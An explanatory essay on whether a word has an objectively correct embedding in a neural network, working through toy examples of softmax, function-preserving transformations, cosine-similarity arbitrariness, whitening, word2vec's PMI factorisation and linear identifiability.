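# Whether a word has an objectively correct embedding in a neural network, and what the answer says about meaning

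## What is a word embedding, and what could make one correct?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a neural network. A neural network is a program that transforms numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, so it cannot work directly on the letters of a word like "red". A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, starts with these lists and predicts the next word. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* reports that each list has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3.

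Researchers once filled in such lists by hand, choosing features such as "furry" or "metallic" and scoring every word on each one. Today the numbers come from training, and people can't interpret most of them. This raises a question that hardly came up with hand-made lists. Is a network's list for "red" correct, or is every embedding relative to the text, design and training run that produced it? To answer that, we first have to specify which vector we mean by "the embedding of red" and what we mean by "correct", since each could mean several things.

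### From a word to a prediction

A network small enough to work through by hand has three input words and two numbers for each: red = (2, 0), orange = (2, 1) and blue = (−1, 2). Each pair is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow from the origin of a plane to the point with those coordinates. The network stores the vectors as rows of a table and turns a word into a vector by looking up its row. Technical papers often write this lookup as a multiplication. Each word gets a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so red is (1, 0, 0), and multiplying this by the table gives red's row.

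One-hot vectors are all at right angles to one another, which makes every word equally unrelated to every other. The rows of the embedding table can't all be at right angles because there are more words than dimensions, just as three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. Real models have even more words per dimension. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives 30,000 to 130,000 vocabulary entries as typical, with 768 to 8,192 numbers per vector.

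The toy network has two possible next words, fire and sky, with the vectors fire = (1, 0) and sky = (0, 1). These vectors make up the readout, the weights (adjustable numbers) that turn a vector into the network's output. A next word's score is the dot product of its vector and the input word's vector, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For red and fire, the score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

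| Word | Embedding | Score of fire | Score of sky | Probability of fire | Probability of sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| orange | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| blue | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Large language models end with the same step. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a next word y after a text x as exp(f(x)·g(y)), divided by the sum of that quantity over the whole vocabulary. Here g(y) is the readout vector of the candidate word, and f(x) is the vector the network has computed for the text so far. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same word can score high in one context and low in another because g(y) stays fixed while f(x) changes with the text. The toy network leaves out all the computation between lookup and readout.

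Training sets the numbers, starting from random values. The random starting point of a run is its seed, and two seeds give two networks from the same recipe. The network then predicts each next word in a text, and after each prediction a small correction to the weights makes the actual next word more probable. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, wrote out these corrections for the models of the time, and they also apply to the toy network. Suppose the text contains "red sky", and the toy network gave sky a probability of only 0.12 after red. The correction moves the vector for red towards the readout of sky and away from the probability-weighted average of all the readouts. With a step size of 0.1, red moves from (2, 0) to about (1.91, 0.09). The readouts also move, fire to (0.82, 0) and sky to (0.18, 1), and the probability of sky after red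 doubles to 0.24.

The input vectors for "orange" and "blue" have not moved. Because the input vectors and the readout are separate tables here, a step changes only the current word's input row but every word's readout row. Press and Wolf conclude from this that the input vectors of rare words receive few corrections. Over many steps, words with similar surroundings get similar corrections, so "dog" ends up nearer to "cat" than to "chair", even though nobody shows the network a colour or an animal.

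The common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Red and orange have a dot product of 4 and lengths of 2 and √5, so their cosine similarity is 4 / (2 × √5), or 0.89. For orange and blue, which are at a right angle, it is exactly 0, and for red and blue it is −0.45. Cosine similarity ignores length, but length affects the network's output. Moving red to (4, 0) changes no cosine but raises the probability of fire after red from 0.88 to 0.98. The same value can also mean different things in different networks. Guha compared dozens of open models and found that in one group the cosines of unrelated words cluster tightly around zero, while in another the average over all pairs is between 0.1 and 0.9. In a network from the second group, 0.89 might not be unusual.

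### Which vector is the embedding of red?

The question has one answer in the toy network, where each colour word has one vector, but it has a great many answers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

Some words have no row of their own, because language models cut text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study that relates readers' brain recordings to the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, mentions "corkscrew", which the model splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". The study represented each word by its last token, so the vector for "corkscrew" at the input stage was the row for "crew".

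A word that does have a row may have two, one for when the network reads it and another for when the network predicts it. If red could also come next in the toy network, it would need a readout vector, which would not have to be (2, 0). Some designers make the two vectors identical by using a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 family uses tied tables in its smaller models and separate tables from 8 billion parameters upwards. It also reports that in a version of the open model OLMo-1B with separate tables, the input and output rows of the same token had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, which is almost none. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised the average to 0.574, which is still only moderate, so a difference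 of coordinates does not explain the whole gap.

A hidden state is the vector that a network holds for an input at a given layer, after taking context into account. A transformer passes the input row through a stack of layers, and each layer adds one part drawn from other positions in the text (attention) and another computed at the position itself (the feed-forward part). A model with 32 layers therefore holds 32 successive hidden states for one occurrence of "red", besides the input row. Different layers also encode information differently. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, applied the final readout to the earlier layers of two 32-billion-parameter models and got almost no correct predictions until near the last layer. When they fitted a separate correction for each layer, the model's eventual first choice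 already ranked highest at about 20% of positions in the first layer. Some of the information was therefore present early on, but in a form that the final readout could not use.

Context gives a word still more vectors. "Red" has the same input row in "a glass of red" and "the company is in the red", but its hidden states differ because they also depend on the preceding words. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the hidden states of the same word across many sentences in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that they were less alike in higher layers. On average, the best single vector for a word explained less than 5% of the variation in its hidden states, after adjusting for the similarity between any two words in these models. That similarity can be large. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have a cosine similarity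 close to 1. The percentage may be different in current models, but their hidden states certainly depend on context too.

The literature does not use "embedding" consistently. *Relational Linear Properties* calls the final hidden state an "embedding", and Bau's (2024) lecture notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describe another paper that does the same and calls the output rows "unembeddings". Two authors who disagree about the embedding of red may therefore be talking about different vectors. It is safest to use "embedding" only for the vector that represents the word, to specify which row is meant where that matters, and to use "hidden state" for what the layers compute from that vector in context.

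### Vehicle and content

The English word "red" and the French word "rouge" are spelled differently but mean the same colour, or very nearly. Philosophers of mind call the physical or numerical item that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. "Red" and "rouge" are two vehicles with one content. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* adds that the vehicle has causal powers and is what produces behaviour.

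In a neural network, the vehicles are vectors, or directions in the space of vectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers confuse vehicle and content when they use the word "feature" sometimes for a direction inside a model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is easy to make the same mistake with embeddings. If one network stores red as (2, 0) and another stores it as (0, 2), the vehicles differ, but the contents may still be the same. A third network that uses (2, 0) for "Tuesday" has the same vehicle as the first network, but presumably with a different content.

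Whether a vector has content at all is a separate question. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can use, whereas philosophers usually require that the state both correlate with something in the world and play the right kind of role in the system. Theories of content differ on what that role is.

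### Five meanings of "correct"

In the most literal sense, an embedding is correct if it has the right numbers. If the correct embedding of "red" is (2, 0), a network with (0, 2) in that row has made an error. Someone who holds this view could argue that training determines the numbers, so they are no more arbitrary than the result of a long calculation. Critics would reply that a second run from another seed ends with different numbers and predicts just as well. Both sides agree that the numbers differ between runs. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) note in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same algorithm twice on the same data will produce two vectors for "cat" that point in different directions.

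They take this to show that the information lies in a vector's relations to all the others, so "correct" might apply to those relations, such as red being close to orange and both being far from blue. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the linguist J. R. Firth, who held that one knows a word by its company, and to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman. In 1970, Shepard and Chipman argued that the mental representation of a square doesn't need four corners itself. It only has to resemble the representation of a rectangle more than that of a flash of green light. They called this kind of match between two patterns of relations a second-order isomorphism. Cowley and colleagues looked for one between water words and temperatures in Celsius inside Google's small model gemma-2-2b. The steps between water words, such as from "icy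 water" to "boiling water", pointed in very different directions from the matching steps in degrees (average cosine 0.07). Even so, the pattern of similarities among the water steps agreed with the pattern among the temperature steps at a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for shuffled labels. Someone who believes in correct embeddings would say that a network that puts red nearer to blue than to orange has got the colours wrong. A doubter would answer that "nearer" depends on a measure somebody has to choose, and that one pattern of relations may fit several different subject matters.

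"Correct" can also mean the form that every good learner reaches. The test is then whether networks agree when trained from different seeds, and preferably with different designs and kinds of data. *VICE* (2022), a method for learning embeddings of concepts, treats similar results from different random starts as a key criterion beyond predictive performance. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) connects such agreement to an old dispute in the philosophy of science, on the grounds that different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns. Those who believe in a correct embedding hold that networks which agree without copying one another have found such a pattern. Doubters reply that the networks had much the same designs and learned from the same human texts, which is enough to make them agree.

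Learners trained on the same bad data can agree and still be wrong, so accuracy about what a word represents is a separate standard from agreement. By this standard, an embedding of "red" would be correct if its position relative to other colour words matched red's place among the colours in physics or human vision. A believer in correct embeddings would say that colours have an order independent of the embedding, which it can match or fail to match. A doubter can borrow a comparison from Quanta Magazine, in which embeddings resemble coordinates in interstellar space that refer to each other and not to any underlying territory, and argue that there is nothing for embeddings to be accurate about.

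Engineers mostly judge embeddings by their usefulness. *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation* (2021) says that the usual practice is to compare cosine similarities with the scores people give to pairs of words, and to treat a close match as a sign that the embeddings are useful. Press and Wolf ran five such comparisons. In word2vec, a simple model that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the input rows did slightly better than the output rows, and tying the two tables lowered the correlation with human judgements from 0.30 to 0.17 on one test. They also tried a small language model with a recurrent network between the tables, trained on the same text. On the same test, its output rows scored 0.27 and its input rows 0.17, while the tied table did about as well as the output rows, at 0.28. Someone who believes in a most useful embedding would say that once the task and the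 measure are settled, it is a matter of fact which vectors do best. A doubter would reply that people choose the task and the measure, and that a different choice can favour a different embedding.

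## Which changes to an embedding leave the network's behaviour the same?

Two training runs with different seeds produce different vectors, but the two networks may also predict differently, so one set of vectors could be better than the other. A better test of whether the vectors are arbitrary is to change them in a single trained network and check whether any output changes. If none does, the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the old vectors to the new ones. A change to the internal vectors and weights that leaves every output the same is called function-preserving. Some papers borrow a term from physics and call it a gauge freedom.

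### One network, many sets of vectors

Let h be the vector for an input word and W the readout, a matrix with one row for each possible next word. Their product, Wh, gives the scores. Let D be a square matrix that transforms each vector into another and has an inverse, D⁻¹, which undoes the transformation. If we replace every h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, the new scores are (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh. The scores are unchanged for every input, so the probabilities are too. Cain (2026) gives this derivation in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* for any hidden state that passes straight into a linear layer.

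In the toy network, let D = diag(1, 3), which triples the second number of each vector and leaves the first alone. Red stays at (2, 0), orange moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), and blue moves from (−1, 2) to (−1, 6). To keep the scores the same, the readout has to divide its second number by 3, so fire stays at (1, 0) and sky becomes (0, 1/3). Orange still scores 2 for fire and 3 × 1/3 = 1 for sky. But its cosine with red falls from 0.89 to 0.55, and its cosine with blue rises from 0 to 0.73, so its nearest neighbour is now blue. Tripling the first number instead gives orange a cosine of 0.99 with red and −0.73 with blue. The same predictions are therefore compatible with orange and blue being similar, unrelated or largely opposite.

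Adding one fixed vector to every row of the readout also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it changes every score for a given input by the same amount and softmax depends only on differences between scores. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the next-word probabilities stay the same for any choice of invertible matrix and any constant vector subtracted from the readout. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from the toy readout gives fire = (0.5, −0.5) and sky = (−0.5, 0.5). The two words' vectors were at right angles and now point in opposite directions, but the probability of fire after red is still 0.88.

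An invariant is a property that a given set of changes leaves untouched. The scores are invariant under the changes described here, and so is position along a line, since a word halfway between red and blue stays halfway between them under any D. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that equal offsets are preserved too. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", it still does after the change. Someone who defines a correct embedding as one with the right relations between words can therefore use offsets and position along a line, but not angles and distances, which can change under D and are the relations people usually measure.

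### Training scores and word tests

Word2vec's training objective already allows different embeddings to do equally well. Each word has two vectors, a target vector for when it is the word in question and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the dot product of target and context vectors for real pairs of neighbours from a text and lowers it for random pairs of words. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) shows that the objective depends only on these dot products. Multiplying every target vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse leaves all the dot products unchanged. With K numbers per vector, A has K × K entries to choose freely, or 90,000 for vectors of length 300.

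Reversing the sign of every number is one of these changes. An embedding and its sign-reversed version are therefore equally probable given the text, and Yrjänäinen and colleagues note that the average over all probable embeddings puts every word at zero. To prevent this, they fix K of the context vectors before training, at any linearly independent values. They prove that the restricted model can fit any text as well as the unrestricted one, and that no change to the embedding now leaves the model's behaviour the same. The embedding is then unique, but only for the chosen values of the K vectors.

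The tests that researchers use to judge embeddings allow fewer changes than the training objective does. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) compared the two in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. The training objective allows multiplication by any invertible matrix, while tests based on cosine similarity allow only rotations, reflections and a uniform scaling of all vectors. For 300-dimensional vectors, the matrix has 90,000 free numbers. Rotations and reflections account for 44,850 of these, and scaling for one. Changes to the other 45,149 can alter a test result without affecting how well the embedding fits the text.

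Latent semantic analysis, an older method, approximates a table of word counts by the product of two smaller tables, one for contexts and one for words. It also produces a list of sizes, one for each dimension. Researchers often multiply the word vectors by some power of these sizes and tune the power to improve test results. Every power fits the counts equally well, as long as the context table is adjusted to match. Carrington and colleagues showed that replacing the sizes with arbitrary numbers sometimes gave even better results. They warn that when one embedding scores higher than another on word tests, the difference may largely depend on which of many equally good solutions somebody happened to pick. A higher score is therefore not enough to support the claim that an embedding is correct because it is useful.

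Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for models that factorise a table in this way. They argue that the learned vectors can vary in ways that make their cosines arbitrary, even though their dot products are unique. They also acknowledge that many papers report good results with cosine similarity.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If all vectors have length 1, he argues, the freedom disappears, and ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by distance. The constraint has to be part of training. Cosines ignore length, so rescaling the vectors of a finished dot-product model to length 1 doesn't change them. In the toy network, the cosine between orange and red would still be 0.89 before the change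 by diag(1, 3) and 0.55 after it.

Even when embeddings are held to unit length during training, a matrix can sometimes change the cosines between them. The constraint generally rules out the stretching of separate dimensions that Steck and colleagues studied, but it doesn't rule out every other matrix. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A matrix that keeps the first and moves the second to (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths and raises the cosine from 0 to 0.6. Ruling out all such matrices in d dimensions takes d(d + 1)/2 vectors pointing in different enough directions. That is about 8.4 million vectors for 4,096 dimensions, while Guha put typical vocabularies at 130,000 entries or fewer. A large model has enough hidden states to rule them out, since every new context produces another one.

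### How far cosines can move

Cain measured the effect in two small trained networks. The first was a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. He multiplied its hidden states by an invertible matrix and corrected the final layer with the inverse. The predictions all stayed the same, and the scores changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.133 on average.

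He also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each hidden state before and after the change, and measured the Jaccard overlap of the two lists, which is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.72. He took this to mean that 28% of the neighbours had changed, but the correct figure is about 16%. Two lists of ten that share 8.4 neighbours contain 11.6 different neighbours in total, and 8.4 / 11.6 is about 0.72, so the change replaced about 1.6 of every ten neighbours.

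The second network sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, with an accuracy of 68%. Here the average cosine changed by only 0.050, but the overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the strength of the change, measured as the ratio between the matrix's largest and smallest stretch. At a ratio of 1 the matrix is a rotation or reflection, and the cosines stayed put. At a ratio of 20 the average change was about 0.08 and the overlap 0.63, which corresponds to 2.3 neighbours in ten. The single nearest neighbour was a different one in 37% of cases. (For comparison, diag(1, 3) has a ratio of 3.)

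Cain chose these matrices himself, so his results show how much cosines can change without affecting the output, but not how much they differ between two separately trained networks. He also changed only one layer at a time in small networks, and notes that larger transformers have parts that may restrict the choice of matrix.

### What narrows the freedom

Many training recipes add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours small numbers. The squares in the toy network's two tables add up to 16, and after the change by diag(1, 3) they add up to 55, so a penalty would favour the original. But the lowest total for any version with the same scores is about 10.5, and in that version orange has a cosine of 0.87 with red and 0.12 with blue. The penalty settles the angles between words but not the orientation of the whole arrangement, because a rotation leaves all sums of squares unchanged.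 Yrjänäinen and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal to use such a penalty to identify word2vec's vectors.

A function that acts on each number separately also restricts the choice. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns blue's (−1, 2) into (0, 2). If blue is first rotated by a quarter turn, to (−2, −1), ReLU returns (0, 0), and no later layer can recover what was lost. Reordering the numbers or multiplying each by a positive factor causes no such loss. Functions like ReLU give a network a privileged basis, a set of axes that its design or training singles out. In a transformer, they act inside the feed-forward part of each layer, on numbers that the layer computes from the hidden state, so they don't single out axes for the hidden states themselves.

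Typical current models normalise a hidden state before a layer uses it, dividing the vector by its length, up to a constant. If the toy network did this, orange's scores would be 0.89 for fire and 0.45 for sky. After the change by diag(1, 3) they would be 0.55 and 0.28, and the probabilities would differ. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating the vector before this step gives the same result as rotating it after. Some models also subtract the average of the vector's numbers first, and for them this is true only of rotations that leave one particular direction in place.

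Each layer also adds its result to the hidden state it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The sum is only right if both parts have been changed in the same way, so all the layers must share a single rotation. An engineer can apply one by rotating the embedding table and every matrix that adds to the stream, then reversing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. This changes no output and no cosine between hidden states, so orange can't switch its nearest neighbour from red to blue. The cosines between hidden states in such a model are therefore largely free of the arbitrariness found in Cain's experiments, though the individual numbers are still as arbitrary as before.

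In an ordinary language model, diag(1, 3) still works in one place, between the last normalisation and the readout, where the network multiplies each number by a learned weight. If we triple the second weight and divide the second number in every readout row by 3, the scores stay the same. The cosines between readout rows therefore depend on an arbitrary scale factor for each dimension. Weight tying removes this freedom, because changing the readout row for "red" would also change its input row.

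The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into corrections of the weights, can also single out axes. The training step on "red sky" that raised the toy network's probability of sky from 0.12 to 0.24 raises it only to 0.23 in the version with the second number tripled, so two networks with identical outputs can learn differently. A rotation makes no such difference under plain gradient descent, the method used in that example, but it does under Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's correction separately, according to the size of that weight's recent corrections. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, investigates why some coordinates of transformer hidden states stand out although the design gives them no special role, and provisionally traces the effect to Adam's separate scaling. Such axes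 result from how the network was trained, and an engineer can still rotate them away afterwards without changing an output.

### Queries and keys

The matrices in an attention layer can also change in some ways without affecting the network's behaviour. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and the hidden states at earlier positions by a matrix W_K to get keys. The dot product of q and a key k determines how much the head draws on that key's position. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix Λ, and W_K by the transpose of Λ's inverse, q·k stays the same for the same reason as in word2vec, and so does the head's output.

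Suppose an attention head computes the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71, and the query (1, 1). The scores are 1 and 2. If we triple the second number of each key and divide the query's by 3, the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 3) and the query becomes (1, 1/3). The scores stay the same, but the cosine of the keys falls to 0.32. The hidden states don't change, because the rescaling happens inside the head. Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about angles may be sound for the residual stream but meaningless for queries and keys in the same model. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. This restricts which changes preserve the scores, but different dimensions can still stretch by different amounts.

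The difference can have practical effects. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, deletes stored keys according to the cosines between them, so it may delete the keys for different words in two versions of a model that give identical outputs. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by the geometry of the keys, since that geometry can change while the computation stays the same. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works well on the models its developers tried.

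### Putting red at a chosen address

If the numbers for red are arbitrary, a designer should be able to choose them in advance without losing anything. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) did this with colours in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. Their networks take in a colour's red, green and blue values, compress them into a vector of four or five numbers with length 1, and reconstruct the original values. The inputs are colours on a screen, not colour words, and the paper makes no claim about human vision. During training, one penalty pulled examples labelled "red" towards (1, 0, 0, 0), and another pushed all the vectors apart. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks from different seeds for each design.

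*Experiment 2.5*, a notebook from the same project, describes a run that assigned a position only to red. Red ended up at (1, 0, 0, 0), and the reconstructions were close to perfect, with a largest squared error of 0.00028. The other vivid hues took up arbitrary positions on the sphere, although similar colours stayed close together. An earlier version had also confined the vivid colours to a plane, where they formed a colour wheel, and its largest error was about ten times higher. The notebook covers a single seed, so the comparison is weak, but fixing red's vector did not visibly harm the network. The other vectors remain undetermined, since the whole arrangement can still rotate about red's axis.

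Other colours can also depend on that axis. In one of the four-number networks, Fraser and Wielopolski removed the part of each vector that pointed towards red. The squared error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 that results from replacing red with medium grey, while lime, purple and cyan were unharmed. They then deleted the axis by setting the weights that write to it and read from it to zero. This damaged red (an error of 0.33) and cyan (0.34) about equally. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that nothing had stopped the network from using the same dimension for other things.

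In *Experiment 2.8*, a penalty pushed every colour away from (−1, 0, 0, 0), the point opposite red, and none remained there. Deleting the first axis still spoiled most colours, and the median error rose from 0.00001 to 0.044. Many greys, pinks and greens had moved into red's half of the sphere, so their first coordinates were also nonzero.

The design that worked gave each colour five numbers and pushed all colours off the whole axis early in training, before moving red onto it. Deleting the axis then raised red's error to 0.34 and did not affect cyan. This was the best of 60 networks, and the others varied considerably. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the damage follows similarity to red exactly, while the average was 0.86. So a designer can choose red's numbers freely, but whether the first number stands for red alone depends on where all the other colours are.

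### Is there a right way to measure angles?

Where cosines are arbitrary, one response is to agree on a standard set of coordinates and measure angles there. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening multiplies every vector by Σ to the power −1/2, where Σ is the average over all vectors h of hhᵀ, the table of products of each vector's numbers. Whitened cosines are the same for all versions of the network that differ by an invertible matrix, because Σ changes along with the vectors and cancels the difference. A believer in correct embeddings could therefore argue that they are the angles the network really has.

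But they depend on which vectors go into the average and how often each one is counted. The table below shows how much this can matter in the toy network. Every row describes a version of the network with exactly the same scores.

| Choice of coordinates | Cosine of orange and red | Cosine of orange and blue |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Second number tripled | 0.55 | 0.73 |
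| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Whitened, each word counted once | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Whitened, red counted ten times | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Orange stays next to red if each word is counted once, but ends up next to blue if every occurrence is counted in a text where red is ten times as common as each of the other two. Both are reasonable ways to take an average, and the network's outputs give no reason to prefer either. Whitening also gives faint variation, which may be little more than noise, the same weight as strong variation. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 50 times as much as the strongest.

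An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The usual one is the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed one based on meaning, the "causal inner product". According to Yao and colleagues, it places causally separable concepts at right angles. These are concepts that can vary independently, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to.

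The proposal has some basis in the network's behaviour. One can push a hidden state in the direction that makes French more likely and check whether the balance between male and female words stays the same. This check multiplies a hidden-state direction by a difference between readout rows, and no function-preserving matrix changes that product. But calling the two concepts perpendicular means comparing two directions in the same space, which requires choosing an inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* states that the outputs are the same for any choice of matrix, so they don't determine which inner product to use. A list of separable concepts narrows the options only a little, because each pair settles at most one of the roughly 8.4 million numbers that define an inner product in 4,096 dimensions. Another assumption has to supply the rest.

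Yao and colleagues also report an objection by Golechha and others, who argue that near-right angles are poor evidence of learned structure. In high dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in size. Whitening can also produce right angles by itself. Whitening the toy network using only red and orange makes the two words exactly perpendicular, although their cosine was 0.89, and the same would happen to any two words that don't lie on one line through the origin. The effect is weaker in a real vocabulary, which has many more words than dimensions. Still, right angles between concepts support the causal inner product only if shuffled or unrelated directions are clearly less perpendicular after the same procedure.

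## What do the data and the training objective fix?

A training text can't determine a single list of numbers for "red", because many sets of vectors give a network the same outputs, but it does rule out most sets. For word2vec, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) describes the sets that remain by showing that training aims at a particular table of numbers, which anyone could compute from the text by counting words.

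### What word counts fix

Word2vec collects real pairs from a text by taking each word together with every neighbour inside a window, for example five words on either side. For each real pair it also makes k random pairs, called negative samples, by keeping the word and drawing a neighbour at random, with common words coming up more often. Yrjänäinen and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over all possible pairs. If a word w and a neighbour c occur n⁺ times among the real pairs and n⁻ times among the random ones, they contribute

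n⁺ log σ(x) + n⁻ log(1 − σ(x)).

Here x is the dot product of w's target vector and c's context vector, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the model's probability that the pair is real. The contribution is greatest where its derivative is zero, at σ(x) = n⁺/(n⁺ + n⁻), which is the same as x = log(n⁺/n⁻). Now let N be the number of real pairs, and let n(w) and n(c) be the numbers of real pairs that contain w as the word and c as the neighbour. Random drawing then makes n⁻ about k × n(w) × n(c) / N, and substituting this gives Levy and Goldberg's formula:

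x = log( n⁺ × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs, of which 100 have "red" as the word and 200 have "wine" as the neighbour. By chance, they would occur together about twice. If they occur together ten times, their PMI is log(10/2), or about 1.61.

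The counts come from the corpus, the body of text used for training, so a wine merchant's catalogue and a highway code would give "red" and "wine" different dot products. The counts also depend on the window size. In "red Spanish wine", "wine" is a neighbour of "red" if the window reaches two words, but not if it reaches only one. Raising k, the number of negative samples per real pair, lowers every dot product by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether "red" has a higher dot product with "wine" than with "sky". The dot product of "red" and "wine" is 1.61 when k is 1, 0 when k is 5 and −1.10 when k is 15.

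Levy and Goldberg's result assumes vectors long enough to reproduce every entry in the table. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that could take 50,000 numbers per word, and word2vec typically uses a few hundred. Vectors that short generally can't match every entry, and common pairs influence the result more because the training objective multiplies each pair's term by its count. For pairs that never occur together, the ideal dot product is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach. A real embedding therefore only approximates the table, and its errors depend on the number of dimensions and on when training stops.

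The PMI table is only one possible table against which an embedding could be judged correct. Carrington and colleagues, citing later work by Levy and others, note that GloVe, another widely used method, factorises a different table computed from the corpus and uses a different measure of error. Even a perfect fit would determine only the dot products between target and context vectors, which leaves the choice of an invertible matrix open.

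### Equal outputs and the linear map

A language model's scores depend on the whole preceding text, so a table of word pairs can't summarise them. Its training objective is still best met by giving each next word the probability with which it actually follows the text so far. Two networks that both reach this ideal agree on the probability of every next word after every text. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, if the readouts of two such networks are varied enough, a single invertible matrix turns every final hidden state of one into the corresponding hidden state of the other. The data then fix the final hidden states except for an invertible linear transformation of all the vectors at once, a property called identifiability up to a linear map.

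The proof is short. Let f(x) be the final hidden state for a text x and g(y) the readout vector of a next word y, and let f′ and g′ be the same things in the other network. Softmax divides all the probabilities for a text by the same sum, so this sum cancels in the ratio of two of them. Taking the logarithm leaves

log( p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) ) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x).

The two networks have the same probabilities, so the right-hand side must also be the same for both:

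(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x).

If each hidden state has M numbers, we can pick M pairs of words and use their readout differences as the columns of a square matrix, L for one network and L′ for the other. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices have inverses, f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A doesn't depend on the text x, so the same matrix converts f(x) to f′(x) for every text.

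The inversion is the step that needs varied readouts. M independent differences require at least M + 1 possible next words. The toy network's vectors have two numbers, so it would need at least three next words, but it has only fire = (1, 0) and sky = (0, 1). Their one difference is (1, −1), so the probabilities fix only the first number of each embedding minus the second. For red this is 2 − 0 = 2. Red could equally be at (3, 1) or (12, 10), and the probability of fire would still be 0.88. If we move red to (3, 1) and leave orange at (2, 1) and blue at (−1, 2), no matrix can describe the change, because a matrix that keeps both orange and blue in place keeps every point of the plane in place, including red.

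A third next word, grass = (0, 0), removes this freedom. Red's first number is the logarithm of fire's probability divided by grass's, and its second is the logarithm of sky's divided by grass's. With red at (2, 0), the probabilities of fire, sky and grass are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Moving red to (3, 1) would change them to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Once the readouts are given, the probabilities fix both of red's numbers. But another network could have sky at (0, 1/3), in which case the formula for A gives diag(1, 3), the matrix that made blue the nearest neighbour of orange.

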